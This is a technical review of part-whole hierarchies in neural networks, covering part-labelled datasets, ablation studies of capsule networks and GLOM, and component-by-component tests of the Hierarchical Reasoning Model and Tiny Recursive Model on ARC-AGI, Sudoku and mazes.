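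The team aimed for three to eight parts per class. A maraca naturally has two parts, a head and a stick, so they divided the stick into a joint and a handle to reach three. An acoustic guitar's strings overlap its fingerboard, so they kept only the fingerboard. They couldn't find a sensible way to divide a flatworm, so its only part is the whole animal.

Two teams can choose different parts even for familiar objects. The earlier Part-ImageNet dataset labelled car parts that included the body and the side mirrors. The PartImageNet++ team judged these labels insufficient and instead marked a car's windows, wheels and front, back, left, right and top sides. They also relabelled the snakes, aeroplanes and bottles.

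This is good evidence that no single scheme suits every class. Some classes have obvious parts, some have parts only because a rule required them, and a few have none. An ordinary network with part labels can cope because it can ignore labels that don't help, but a model that has to decide from the parts alone can't. ROCK can't handle a basketball, for example, because its rules require at least two parts that touch. Li and colleagues suggest treating the curved lines on the ball as parts.

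The number of parts is also a problem. Biederman's theory was attractive because 36 geons could describe millions of objects. PartImageNet++ has about 3,300 parts for 1,000 classes, because a cat's head and a bird's head count as different parts. The two-stage model has so many parameters because it needs an output for each part. A shared list with one entry for "head" would be much shorter, but the model would have to tell a cat from a bird by finer differences or by how the parts fit together. As the traffic signs show, shared parts can do very badly when classes differ only in a small detail.

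## Capsule networks tested component by component

A part-based classifier needs a dictionary of image patches or a hand-written list of parts. A capsule network is meant to find the parts itself and assign them to wholes separately for each image. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the version that most later work starts from. It differs from an ordinary convolutional network in five main components, so other researchers could remove or replace them one at a time to see which matter.

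### Vectors, votes and routing by agreement

A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector for one kind of part or object, whereas a single neuron in an ordinary network outputs one number. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is in the image. Its direction represents the properties of that part or object, especially its pose (position, size and orientation). If a wheel tilts, the wheel capsule's vector should change direction but keep its length.

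Each lower capsule i predicts the output of each upper capsule j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a matrix:

û(j|i) = W(i,j) uᵢ.

This prediction is the lower capsule's vote. Training sets the matrix W, which ideally captures how the part sits within the whole. One matrix might convert the pose of a wheel into the pose of the bicycle, and another might do the same for handlebars. When the bicycle leans, both parts lean with it, so their votes change together and still agree. The matrices stay the same, so the network should recognise bicycles at angles absent from its training data.

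The upper capsule takes a weighted sum of its votes and then squashes the result to a length below 1:

sⱼ = Σᵢ c(i,j) û(j|i),

vⱼ = [‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)] × sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖.

A sum of length 2 becomes an output of length 4/5, while a sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01. The weights come from scores b(i,j), which start at zero:

c(i,j) = exp b(i,j) / Σₖ exp b(i,k).

After each round, the network adds vⱼ · û(j|i) to the score b(i,j). This product is large when the vote points in the same direction as the upper capsule's output, so votes that agree with the majority gain weight. Sabour and colleagues call this routing by agreement and recommend three rounds.

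Suppose the lower capsules represent a wheel and handlebars, and the upper ones a bicycle and a pram. The table shows one round with made-up votes. The two parts' votes match for the bicycle's pose but differ for the pram's.

| | Bicycle | Pram |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel's vote | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Handlebars' vote | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Starting weight of each vote | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
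| Output after squashing | (0.80, 0) | (0.47, 0.47) |
| Length of output | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Agreement of each vote with the output | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| New weight of each vote | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Length of output with new weights | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The new weight for the bicycle is e^1.60 / (e^1.60 + e^0.94), or 0.66. Each lower capsule's weights add up to 1, so the pram's weight falls by as much as the bicycle's rises.

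If this process continued until each part sent nearly all its output to one upper capsule, every part would have a single parent. With several layers of capsules, the strong connections would form a parse tree of the image, from spokes to wheels to bicycles. In another photograph, the same wheel capsule could connect to the pram. The decomposition would therefore be learned, and people could read the tree to see how the network had interpreted the image.

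The original network had only one routing step, from 1,152 lower capsules to ten upper ones, one for each digit. Its margin loss pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the others below 0.1. A second network is trained to reconstruct the input from the correct capsule's vector alone, which encourages that vector to retain details such as slant and stroke width. The error rate was 0.25% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network, and 5.2% on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, compared with 8.1%.

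### A plain network that did better

The most direct evidence for the claim about viewpoints came from a test on distorted digits. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits placed at random positions on a black background, then tested them on digits that were also rotated, slanted and stretched. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training when both networks had about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. The capsule network scored 79% on the distorted digits and the convolutional network scored 66%.

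*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) compared these results with those of simplified capsule networks and a better convolutional network. All the networks in the table had 99.22% or 99.23% accuracy on undistorted digits.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on distorted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4M | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5M | 79% |
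| Capsule network, no routing | 13.5M | 81.81% |
| Capsule network, shared matrices | 7.5M | 89.03% |
| Capsule network, shared matrices and no routing | 7.5M | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3M | 94.11% |

Removing routing, which gives every vote the same fixed weight, raised accuracy by about three points with the original matrices and four with shared ones. In a separate ablation without early stopping, averaged over five runs, adding routing to the simplified capsule network lowered its accuracy from 93.55% to 90.07%.

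The convolutional network with average pooling has the same two convolutional layers as the capsule network. It then averages each feature over the whole image and classifies the digit from those averages, so a loop counts the same wherever it appears. The original baseline instead passed the features at every position to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position, so what they learn about a loop in one place doesn't carry over to another.

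The original capsule network has a similar weakness because its matrices also differ by position. Sharing them across positions and weighting all votes equally makes the capsule layer work much like average pooling, which explains why the simplified capsule network came within a point of the plain one. On artificial hierarchies, too, convolutional networks got most of their advantage from using the same filters at every position.

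Gu and colleagues also blame the baseline's smaller filters, which covered 5 × 5 pixels while the capsule network's covered 9 × 9. Their figures only partly support this. With 7 × 7 filters in both networks, the capsule network scored 75.8% and the baseline about 67%, hardly more than with 5 × 5 filters. With 3 × 3 filters, the baseline scored 64.6% and the capsule network 61.4%. Average pooling made a much larger difference, since a network with it scored 91.0% even with 5 × 5 filters.

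There is also some doubt about which baseline produced the original 66%. Gu and colleagues describe it as a network with 35.4 million parameters and no pooling, while Sabour and colleagues wrote that it used max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each small region) and had about as many parameters as the capsule network. Gu and colleagues got 66.08% when they trained the 35.4-million-parameter network. Their result for the plain network with average pooling holds whichever baseline Sabour and colleagues used.

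### Where routing helped

Every component of the capsule network helped on overlapping digits. Routing raised accuracy from 90.07% to 93.26%. Sharing the matrices lowered it to 86.44%, and average pooling also did badly, because averaging over the whole image mixes the two digits' features.

Routing also raised accuracy on the training images, from 90.28% to 94.03%. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that it helps by letting the network fit more complicated functions, not by assigning strokes to the right digit. A convolutional network with fully connected layers and large filters reached 97.11%, against 95.18% for the capsule network in the same comparison. But no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on every task, because the pooling that solved the first task hurt performance on the second.

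Sabour and colleagues had found that changing one number in a capsule and redrawing the digit could change the digit's width or stroke thickness. To test whether single numbers have a meaning, Gu and colleagues also measured how far the effect of a change in the image, such as a rotation, was concentrated in a few of the capsule's numbers. The score for rotation was 0.0325 without routing and 0.0031 with it, so routing made the effect less concentrated. Squashing and redrawing the image from the correct class's capsule both made it more concentrated, and an ordinary network can use these two components too.

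### Looking for the parse tree

These experiments measured how routing affects accuracy, but not whether it builds a tree. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues examined the connections directly in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023). They trained 121 architectures with one to eight routing layers, 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10.

If the connections form a parse tree, they should differ between images with different contents. To measure this for one capsule with n possible targets in the next layer, Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate

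D = (1/n) Σᵢ std(cᵢ) / √[(1 − 1/n)/n],

where cᵢ is the weight of the connection to target i and std is its standard deviation over many images. The denominator is the standard deviation for ideal routing, in which the capsule sends everything to one target for each image and uses all n targets equally often. D is then 1. If the weights never change, D is 0. Multiplying D by n gives the effective number of targets. For example, a capsule with four possible targets that alternates between two of them has D = 0.58 and 2.3 effective targets.

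The table gives averages over ten networks trained on digits. Each network has 16 capsules in each of its first four layers and ten in its output layer. A capsule counts as dead if its output stays close to zero for all images.

| Layer | Live capsules | D | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

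Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing in layers 2 and 3 almost static because the effective number of targets there is below two. In a similar network with 32 capsules per layer, it was 1.37 and 1.61 in those layers on CIFAR-10. But D is about the same in the first three layers. The effective number of targets falls mainly because the next layer has fewer live capsules, so capsule deaths may be a more basic problem than the routing.

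Two other findings don't depend on this measure. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so the lengths of their vectors didn't indicate which parts were present. When the experimenters rotated or stretched a digit, the capsules' vectors changed in length, although only their directions should have changed.

These networks still classified 99.2% of undistorted digits correctly. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a capsule network has built a parse tree.

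### Why capsules die

A capsule can stop learning because its vote is the product of its output u and a matrix W. If u and W were single numbers, the gradient of the vote with respect to each would equal the other. Reducing both from 0.5 to 0.01 would therefore make both gradients 50 times smaller, and at zero they would vanish. Mitterreiter and colleagues proved the general version of this and found that capsules whose outputs reached zero during training never recovered. The output layer doesn't have this problem because the loss acts directly on the lengths of its vectors.

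This explains why dead capsules stay dead, but not why they become weak. A likely cause is that upper capsules compete for input, because each lower capsule divides a total weight of 1 among them. An upper capsule that gets little weight from all of them receives almost no input. In a transformer's attention layers, the weights instead add up to 1 for each receiving unit, so every unit gets a full share. Mitterreiter and colleagues say this is why attention avoids the vanishing gradients.

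The result resembles module collapse on artificial tasks, and it was worse in deeper networks. In one network with 32 capsules per layer, only three in the fourth layer remained active. Adding routing layers, which are the levels of the hierarchy, lowered the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% with two layers to 69% with four and 43% with six.

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that no parse tree forms in these networks. They argue in part that a layer with fewer live capsules than classes can't carry separate information for each class. That claim is too strong, because six capsules with eight numbers each can distinguish ten digits by their combined outputs. But a layer that encodes digits this way would not give each part its own capsule, as a parse tree requires.

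They also write that fixed, equal weights give better accuracy than learned routing. This was true on distorted digits for all 21 of the best architectures they list. On CIFAR-10, however, learned routing equalled or beat equal weights in all 21 listed architectures, and some deeper networks with equal weights hardly learned at all. The CIFAR-10 list somewhat favours learned routing because it contains the architectures that did best with that method. Even so, these results and those on overlapping digits suggest that routing can help with some tasks without producing a parse tree.

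### Attacks on capsule networks

The part of the network that redraws its input can be used to detect adversarial examples. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the network will redraw the image from its capsule for 9, and the result may differ noticeably from the input. A large difference is therefore a sign of a possible attack. This is a version of the original argument for robustness, that the parts must be consistent with the whole. Gu and colleagues cite two 2020 papers by Yao Qin and co-authors that found this useful for detection. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton were among the co-authors of the first. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper in which capsule networks with a different routing method resisted attacks well.

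By contrast, in 2019 Felix Michels and co-authors found that capsule networks were as easy to fool as convolutional ones. In 2021, Jindong Gu, Baoyuan Wu and Volker Tresp designed an attack for capsule networks that targeted the votes. It lowered robust accuracy and helped adversarial examples get past the detector. Gu and colleagues left adversarial robustness out of their own experiments because they judged that no solid conclusion was possible while new attacks and defences kept overturning earlier results.

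The successful attacks deserve more weight than the failed ones, because a defence that survives may only have faced weak attacks. Some capsule networks may be more robust than convolutional ones, but there is no good evidence that capsule networks in general are.

*MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer positive result with the same weakness, since it used neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for its network. It tested two sizes of a new capsule network on CIFAR-10 against a one-step gradient attack and a ten-step version. The large network stayed accurate as the attacks got stronger, but the small one became less accurate than the original capsule network once the perturbation limit exceeded 0.01.

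The training loss of capsule networks could also hide a vulnerability. The margin loss is exactly zero once the correct capsule's length is above 0.9 and all the others are below 0.1, so an attack that follows the gradient of this loss gets no direction for images that the network classifies this confidently. This would be gradient masking, and an attack on the capsule lengths themselves would avoid it.

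### Moving to larger images

Sabour and colleagues already had more trouble with photographs than with digits. Seven of their networks combined had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. They suggested that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and that the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size to do this.

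The original design's parameter count also grows quickly with image size, because it has a matrix for every pair of lower and upper capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that its routing layer would need 1.5 million parameters for 28 × 28 digits but 44 billion for ImageNet, with 224 × 224 images and 1,000 classes. Designers can avoid this by using more convolutional layers to reduce the number of lower capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite a best capsule accuracy on ImageNet of 60.07%, from a 2019 network with another form of routing, compared with 90.88% for a transformer-based model.

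Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't close this gap. Hu and colleagues reached 92.88% on CIFAR-10, the highest score among the capsule networks they compared, but they tested no images larger than 32 × 32 pixels. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's survey reached 99.5%, although that comparison ignores model size. Hu's network replaces repeated rounds of routing with a single step that compares votes from fine and coarse versions of the image. It still scored 92.56% with the original routing method. Hu and colleagues didn't try equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of routing was necessary.

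*Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) applies dynamic routing to photographs of fruit, some originally 1024 × 768 pixels. This is a step towards realistic images, but its datasets have only 12 to 81 classes, and the one with the largest photographs has 2,633 images. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes two barriers to using larger, more realistic datasets: the computation needed for repeated routing and the practice of assigning each capsule a specific type of part.

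### GLOM: a parse tree without routing

One reply to these results is that the parse tree is a sound idea that the 2017 network implemented poorly. Hinton, who helped to invent capsules, took roughly this position in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021). He acknowledged that capsules had not scaled well and blamed the decision to dedicate each one permanently to a type of part. A designer then has to decide whether a car headlight and an eye are the same type. If they share a capsule, it can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. If they don't, the network can't reuse what they have in common. Preventing capsules from dying wouldn't solve this problem.

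Hinton's proposal, GLOM, divides the image into small locations and gives each one a stack of about five vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy, instead of using dedicated capsules. At a location on someone's nostril, the vectors might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. All locations on the face should end up with nearly the same vector at the face level, while those on the nose and mouth have different vectors one level down. Each "island" of matching vectors is a node of the parse tree, so the tree can change from image to image while the network's connections stay the same.

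The network reaches this state through repeated updates. Each new vector is a weighted average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby locations. In the last of these, location x gives location y the weight

w(x,y) = exp(β Lₓ · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β Lₓ · L_z),

where Lₓ is the vector at location x and β controls how strongly the weighting favours similar vectors. Locations that already resemble each other therefore become more alike. Predictions can also change during the process, whereas a capsule's votes stay fixed during routing. This helps with ambiguous parts, such as a circle that could be either the left or the right eye. The designer still fixes the number of levels.

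Hinton wrote that the GLOM paper did not describe a working system. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) tested a simplified version on artificial objects made of five ellipses, such as a face or a sheep. The network formed the expected islands, even when two objects overlapped, and coped well with strong noise. However, it trained on labels for the whole objects, and it received the exact position and shape of every ellipse instead of pixels. The experiment therefore shows that GLOM can group parts it is given, but it did not test whether GLOM can find those parts in an image.

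In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) built a version called Agglomerator that starts from pixels. They tested it on small images, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reported that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of current methods with fewer parameters. Radwan and Shehata (2024) report in *FedPartWhole* that later work found Agglomerator fails on more complex natural images.

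In one test, a model trains on three styles of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies images in a fourth, such as sketches. Radwan and Shehata's own GLOM-type network averaged 75.7% accuracy over seven classes, compared with 34.8% for Agglomerator and 55.0% for a small convolutional network. With other training methods, its lead over the convolutional network ranged from 4 to 28 points.

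But this network is given the hierarchy instead of having to discover it. Segment Anything, a model trained on more than a billion object outlines, first divides the image into wholes, parts and smaller parts. Another pretrained network converts these into GLOM's starting vectors, which the GLOM-type network updates only once. The islands that Radwan and Shehata display come from before that update, so they are evidence that Segment Anything can find parts, not that GLOM can.

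In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) write that a full implementation of GLOM is still elusive. Their previous system imitated a large pretrained vision model, and the system's internal vectors collapsed when they trained it only to classify images. It also relied on the assumption that a transformer's layers naturally encode parts and wholes, which they say proved wrong. They now propose storing the relation between a part and a whole in the angle between the two vectors. Most of their demonstrations use one vector for a whole and three for its parts, and they leave the accuracy results for a later paper.

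## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model tested without its hierarchy

In capsule networks and GLOM, the levels of the hierarchy stand for parts and wholes. A model can also be hierarchical because a slower level of computation directs a faster one. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a small puzzle-solving network with two such levels. They describe the slow level as handling abstract planning and the fast level as handling detailed computation, a division they took from neuroscience. Other researchers soon removed the slow level, merged it with the fast one or added further levels, which provides unusually direct evidence on what this hierarchy contributes.

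### Two states that change at different speeds

HRM takes in a puzzle as a grid of cells and outputs a completed grid. In between, it keeps two internal states, each with 512 numbers for every cell. The low-level state z_L changes at every step:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x),

where x is the encoded puzzle and f_L is a transformer with four layers. After two of these steps, the high-level state z_H changes once:

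z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L).

Here f_H is another four-layer transformer with the same design but its own parameters. HRM runs this cycle twice, for four low-level updates and two high-level ones. An output layer then computes the answer from z_H alone.

Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly tend to settle, so that each update changes the state less than the last and further steps add almost nothing. HRM's two speeds are meant to solve this problem. The low-level state can settle for a while, but the next change in z_H gives it a new starting point. On a Sudoku, for example, the slow level might hold a guess about one cell while the fast level works out the consequences.

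The six updates form one segment. In its outer refinement loop, HRM can run up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the previous one's final states, so later segments can correct earlier answers. Over 16 segments, the data pass through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers. After each segment, a small extra output estimates the value of continuing and the value of stopping, which is high if the current answer is likely to be completely correct. Training moves on to another puzzle when stopping has the higher value.

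Training scores the answer and adjusts the parameters after every segment. To save memory, it computes gradients through only the last update of each module and treats everything before that as fixed. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about networks whose states have stopped changing.

### The benchmarks and the original claims

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles designed to test whether a system can work out a new rule from very few examples. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

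Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme from puzzles that people find exceptionally hard and some easier ones. A good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade puzzles. The standard version has 1,000 training puzzles. In a third benchmark, Maze-Hard, the model must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze.

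HRM, which has 27 million parameters and no pretraining, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%. HRM also solved 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles and 74.5% of the mazes. Wang and colleagues describe its Sudoku performance as nearly perfect, but that description seems to refer to a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

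An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved no Sudokus or mazes. But it lacked both HRM's two-level design and its halting mechanism, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

The other evidence for the hierarchy was a comparison with mouse brains. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each state varies in, using the participation ratio

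(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λs are the amounts of variance along each direction. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k. In the trained network it was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one, while in an untrained network it was about 41 for both. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. It also has a less interesting explanation. If z_H simply stores the current answer, it will vary in many directions because every puzzle has a different answer.

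### Changing one component at a time

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first tested HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. HRM scored 32%, compared with the 41% that ARC Prize cites for the public tasks. Some drop is normal because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Nine points is on the high side, but a model that had merely overfitted to the public tasks would probably have scored 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

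ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. The two models performed equally with a single segment, and the gap narrowed again with many segments. HRM does more computation per segment, which could explain part of its small lead. But changing the number of high-level or low-level steps from two made HRM worse, so its schedule had some effect.

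The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement during training raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one segment to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop, not from using it on test puzzles. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one, so training with refinement apparently improves even the first answer.

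### A separate vector for every puzzle

ARC Prize also found that when HRM solves a test grid, it receives only that grid and an identification number for the task, not the task's example pairs. Each number has its own learned vector, and training on the example pairs has to store the task's rule in that vector and in the network's shared parameters. If the rule is to recolour the largest shape, the vector has to make the network do that whenever the vector is in the input.

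The roughly 1,000 training tasks therefore include the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, though not their test answers. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those 400 tasks alone. Most of its performance came from fitting the tasks it would be tested on, with limited help from other tasks. This is a legitimate way to solve ARC, but HRM can't attempt a new task without further training.

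The figure of 27 million parameters also excludes the vectors. HRM trains on up to 1,000 altered copies of each task, with rotated grids or swapped colours, and each copy has its own number and vector. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 448.7 million parameters in the table of vectors and 27.3 million in the network. At 512 parameters per vector, the table holds about 876,000 vectors.

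In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the Tiny Recursive Model, a simplified successor of HRM, relies on these vectors. With the correct numbers it solved 40% of the tasks. With random numbers or a single blank one, it solved none. The usual procedure runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of each test grid, reverses the alterations and takes the most common answer. With one unaltered grid and no voting, accuracy fell to 29.25%. The model needed little recursion at test time. With voting, it reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its fourth.

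### Removing the slow module

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers, keeping the total number of layers the same. This version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. HRM's released code uses learned halting during training but almost always runs the maximum number of segments in evaluation. Ge and colleagues tried learned halting in evaluation too, but running every segment still gave the best results.

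*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks of similar size on Sudoku-Extreme. Two of them repeatedly updated a single state and solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles, about as many as HRM. A transformer without repetition solved less than 1%. The single-state figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the saved version of the network that scored best on the test puzzles. Two epochs later, the better network solved only 25.4%. The experiment still shows that repetition is essential on this task and that a slow module isn't needed to match HRM.

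These results are consistent with ARC Prize's transformer experiment, which used a different benchmark. But the tests compare whole designs at HRM's level of accuracy, and the slow state mattered more in a network that solves many more puzzles.

### One network, two states

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, by simplifying HRM. It has one two-layer network where HRM has two four-layer ones. It also interprets the states differently. The high-level state becomes the current answer y, and the low-level state becomes z, the working notes that help to improve the answer:

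z ← f(x + y + z), six times,

y ← f(y + z), once.

The same network f does both jobs, but only one of them takes the puzzle x as input. Each segment repeats the sequence three times. Training computes gradients through all seven updates of the last repetition, whereas HRM's shortcut covers only two.

TRM raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 87.4%. The table shows what happened when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature at a time.

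| Network | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate networks for y and z | 82.4 |
| TRM with six sets of working notes | 77.6 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9 |
| TRM with HRM's gradient shortcut | 56.5 |

TRM performed worse with separate networks for the slow and fast updates, even though they doubled its parameters. The gradient shortcut reduced its performance the most, almost to HRM's level. The theorem behind the shortcut requires the states to have settled, but HRM applies it after only four updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the states are still changing substantially at that point, even in the longer runs that Wang and colleagues plotted.

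The 87.4% also depends on a design choice that suits Sudoku in particular. This 5-million-parameter version replaces attention with a layer that has a fixed weight for every pair of cells. In Sudoku, the same pairs of cells always constrain each other, so fixed weights are a good inductive bias. In mazes, the walls determine which cells affect each other, and the fixed-weight version solved none of them. The 7-million-parameter version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

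ARC scores like these were impressive for small models in 2025, but large models have since scored far higher. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 90% or more on both versions of the benchmark, at a negligible cost per task. That model is vastly larger than TRM and learned from far more data, so its scores don't show whether small networks benefit from two levels. But because of those scores, HRM's lead over the language models of its time is no longer an argument for its design.

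### Sharing parameters or separating them

The advantage of a single shared network in TRM doesn't hold for every task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Sharing was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting patterns in Conway's Game of Life, and the two performed almost equally on an arithmetic task.

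They conclude that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed. They are right that the model doesn't need separate parameters, but both of their designs kept a slow state and a fast one, as TRM does, so the experiment didn't test a model without two speeds.

Some training choices had much larger effects. The arithmetic task was to fill in the missing operators of a sum, and the hardest test used results larger than any in training. Two versions of the model computed gradients through the same number of updates but placed those updates differently in the slow and fast cycles. One scored 71.2% on the hardest test and the other 17.9%, although the second did better on results within the training range. Each version had only one training run. In the Game of Life, a set of measures that limit and smooth changes to the states raised average accuracy only from 62.0% to 66.1%, but cut the standard deviation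 between runs from 3.3 points to 0.1. Researchers who compare two hierarchies without controlling for such choices could easily mistake an effect of the training method for an effect of the hierarchy.

### More levels and fewer

TRM's Sudoku results also provide the best evidence that two states are useful. With one state, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to a single state having to store both the answer and the intermediate reasoning, which interfere with each other.

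Splitting the notes into six sets lowered accuracy to 77.6%, but this doesn't test the effect of adding a slower level, because each set changes once per repetition and none collects several updates from a faster one. Neri and colleagues did test an intermediate level in three models, including HRM and TRM. It changed after every two fast updates and used the same parameters as the fast level. They found no consistent benefit, but their training budget was so small that every version, with or without the extra level, solved almost no tasks. Whether a third level can help is still unknown.

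Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, went back to a single state and made different parts of it change at different speeds. Leaving out a normalisation step, each of the state's 512 channels follows the rule

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x),

where a is a fixed rate for that channel. A channel with a = 1 always takes the network's latest output. The slowest channel has a = 1/49, so it moves only 2% of the way towards each new output. If the output then stays the same for a whole segment of 21 updates, the channel gets 35% of the way there. The answer comes only from the slower half of the channels, so a brief change in the fast channels has little effect on it.

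In its developers' own comparison, this model reached 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, while TRM reached 88.3%. These figures come from the best point in training, averaged over two runs. By the end of training, TRM had fallen to 77.3%, while this model was still at 91.2%. The table gives end-of-training results for other versions.

| Version | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
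| Full model | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Answer from all channels | 97.1 | 86.9 |
| One rate (1/7) for every channel | 96.1 | 81.9 |
| No averaging | 99.3 | 55.0 |

Without averaging, the model solved almost every training puzzle but just over half of the test puzzles, so it must have been memorising. Glass and colleagues therefore regard slow updating as regularisation, a restriction that makes memorising harder. The network can affect the answer only by producing much the same output over many updates. They argue that the slow state in HRM and TRM has the same effect.

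The training figures support this account, because every version that fitted the training puzzles better did worse on the test. The spread of speeds added nine points over a single shared rate, so a difference in time scale can be a useful inductive bias even when no part of the network is dedicated to planning. However, all of these component tests used Sudoku. The new model also beat TRM on a collection of six other pencil-puzzle datasets, with best scores of 84.7% and 76.3%, but the two were about equal on mazes.

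HRM's gradient shortcut could explain why networks with one state match HRM but fall well short of TRM. HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus and TRM with the shortcut solved 56.5%, close to the scores of single-state networks without averaging in two of the other studies. The shortcut may have limited HRM's performance so much that its slow state could contribute little. A single-state TRM trained with the shortcut would help to test this, but Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't report one.

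### Where the solution is stored

To investigate whether HRM's high-level state holds a plan, which accuracy alone can't show, Rodrigues and Kang altered one state while the network was running. They either set it to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of Sudoku cells with the correct digit and the share of maze answers with a valid path. HRM runs 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15.

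| Change | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in segment 15 | −26.0 | less than 1 point lost | −38.5 | at most 4.5 points lost |
| Replaced in segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced in segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

On Sudoku, the solution is in the high-level state. Replacing that state at the end with one from another puzzle left only about 12% of the cells correct, little more than random digits would give, because the output shifted towards the other puzzle. Freezing the high-level state from segment 1 onwards lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from segment 4 onwards lowered it by only 2.0. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect, but that state is still necessary, since setting either state to zero in every segment lowered accuracy by 19.3 points.

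On mazes, the unfinished path is mainly in the low-level state. Replacing this state with one from another maze ruined about half of the paths, while replacing the high-level state did hardly any harm until the last segment. The high-level state matters at the end partly because it is the output layer's only input. Setting the low-level state to zero in a single segment did much less damage than replacing it, probably because the network can rebuild a missing path from the maze but is misled by a wrong one.

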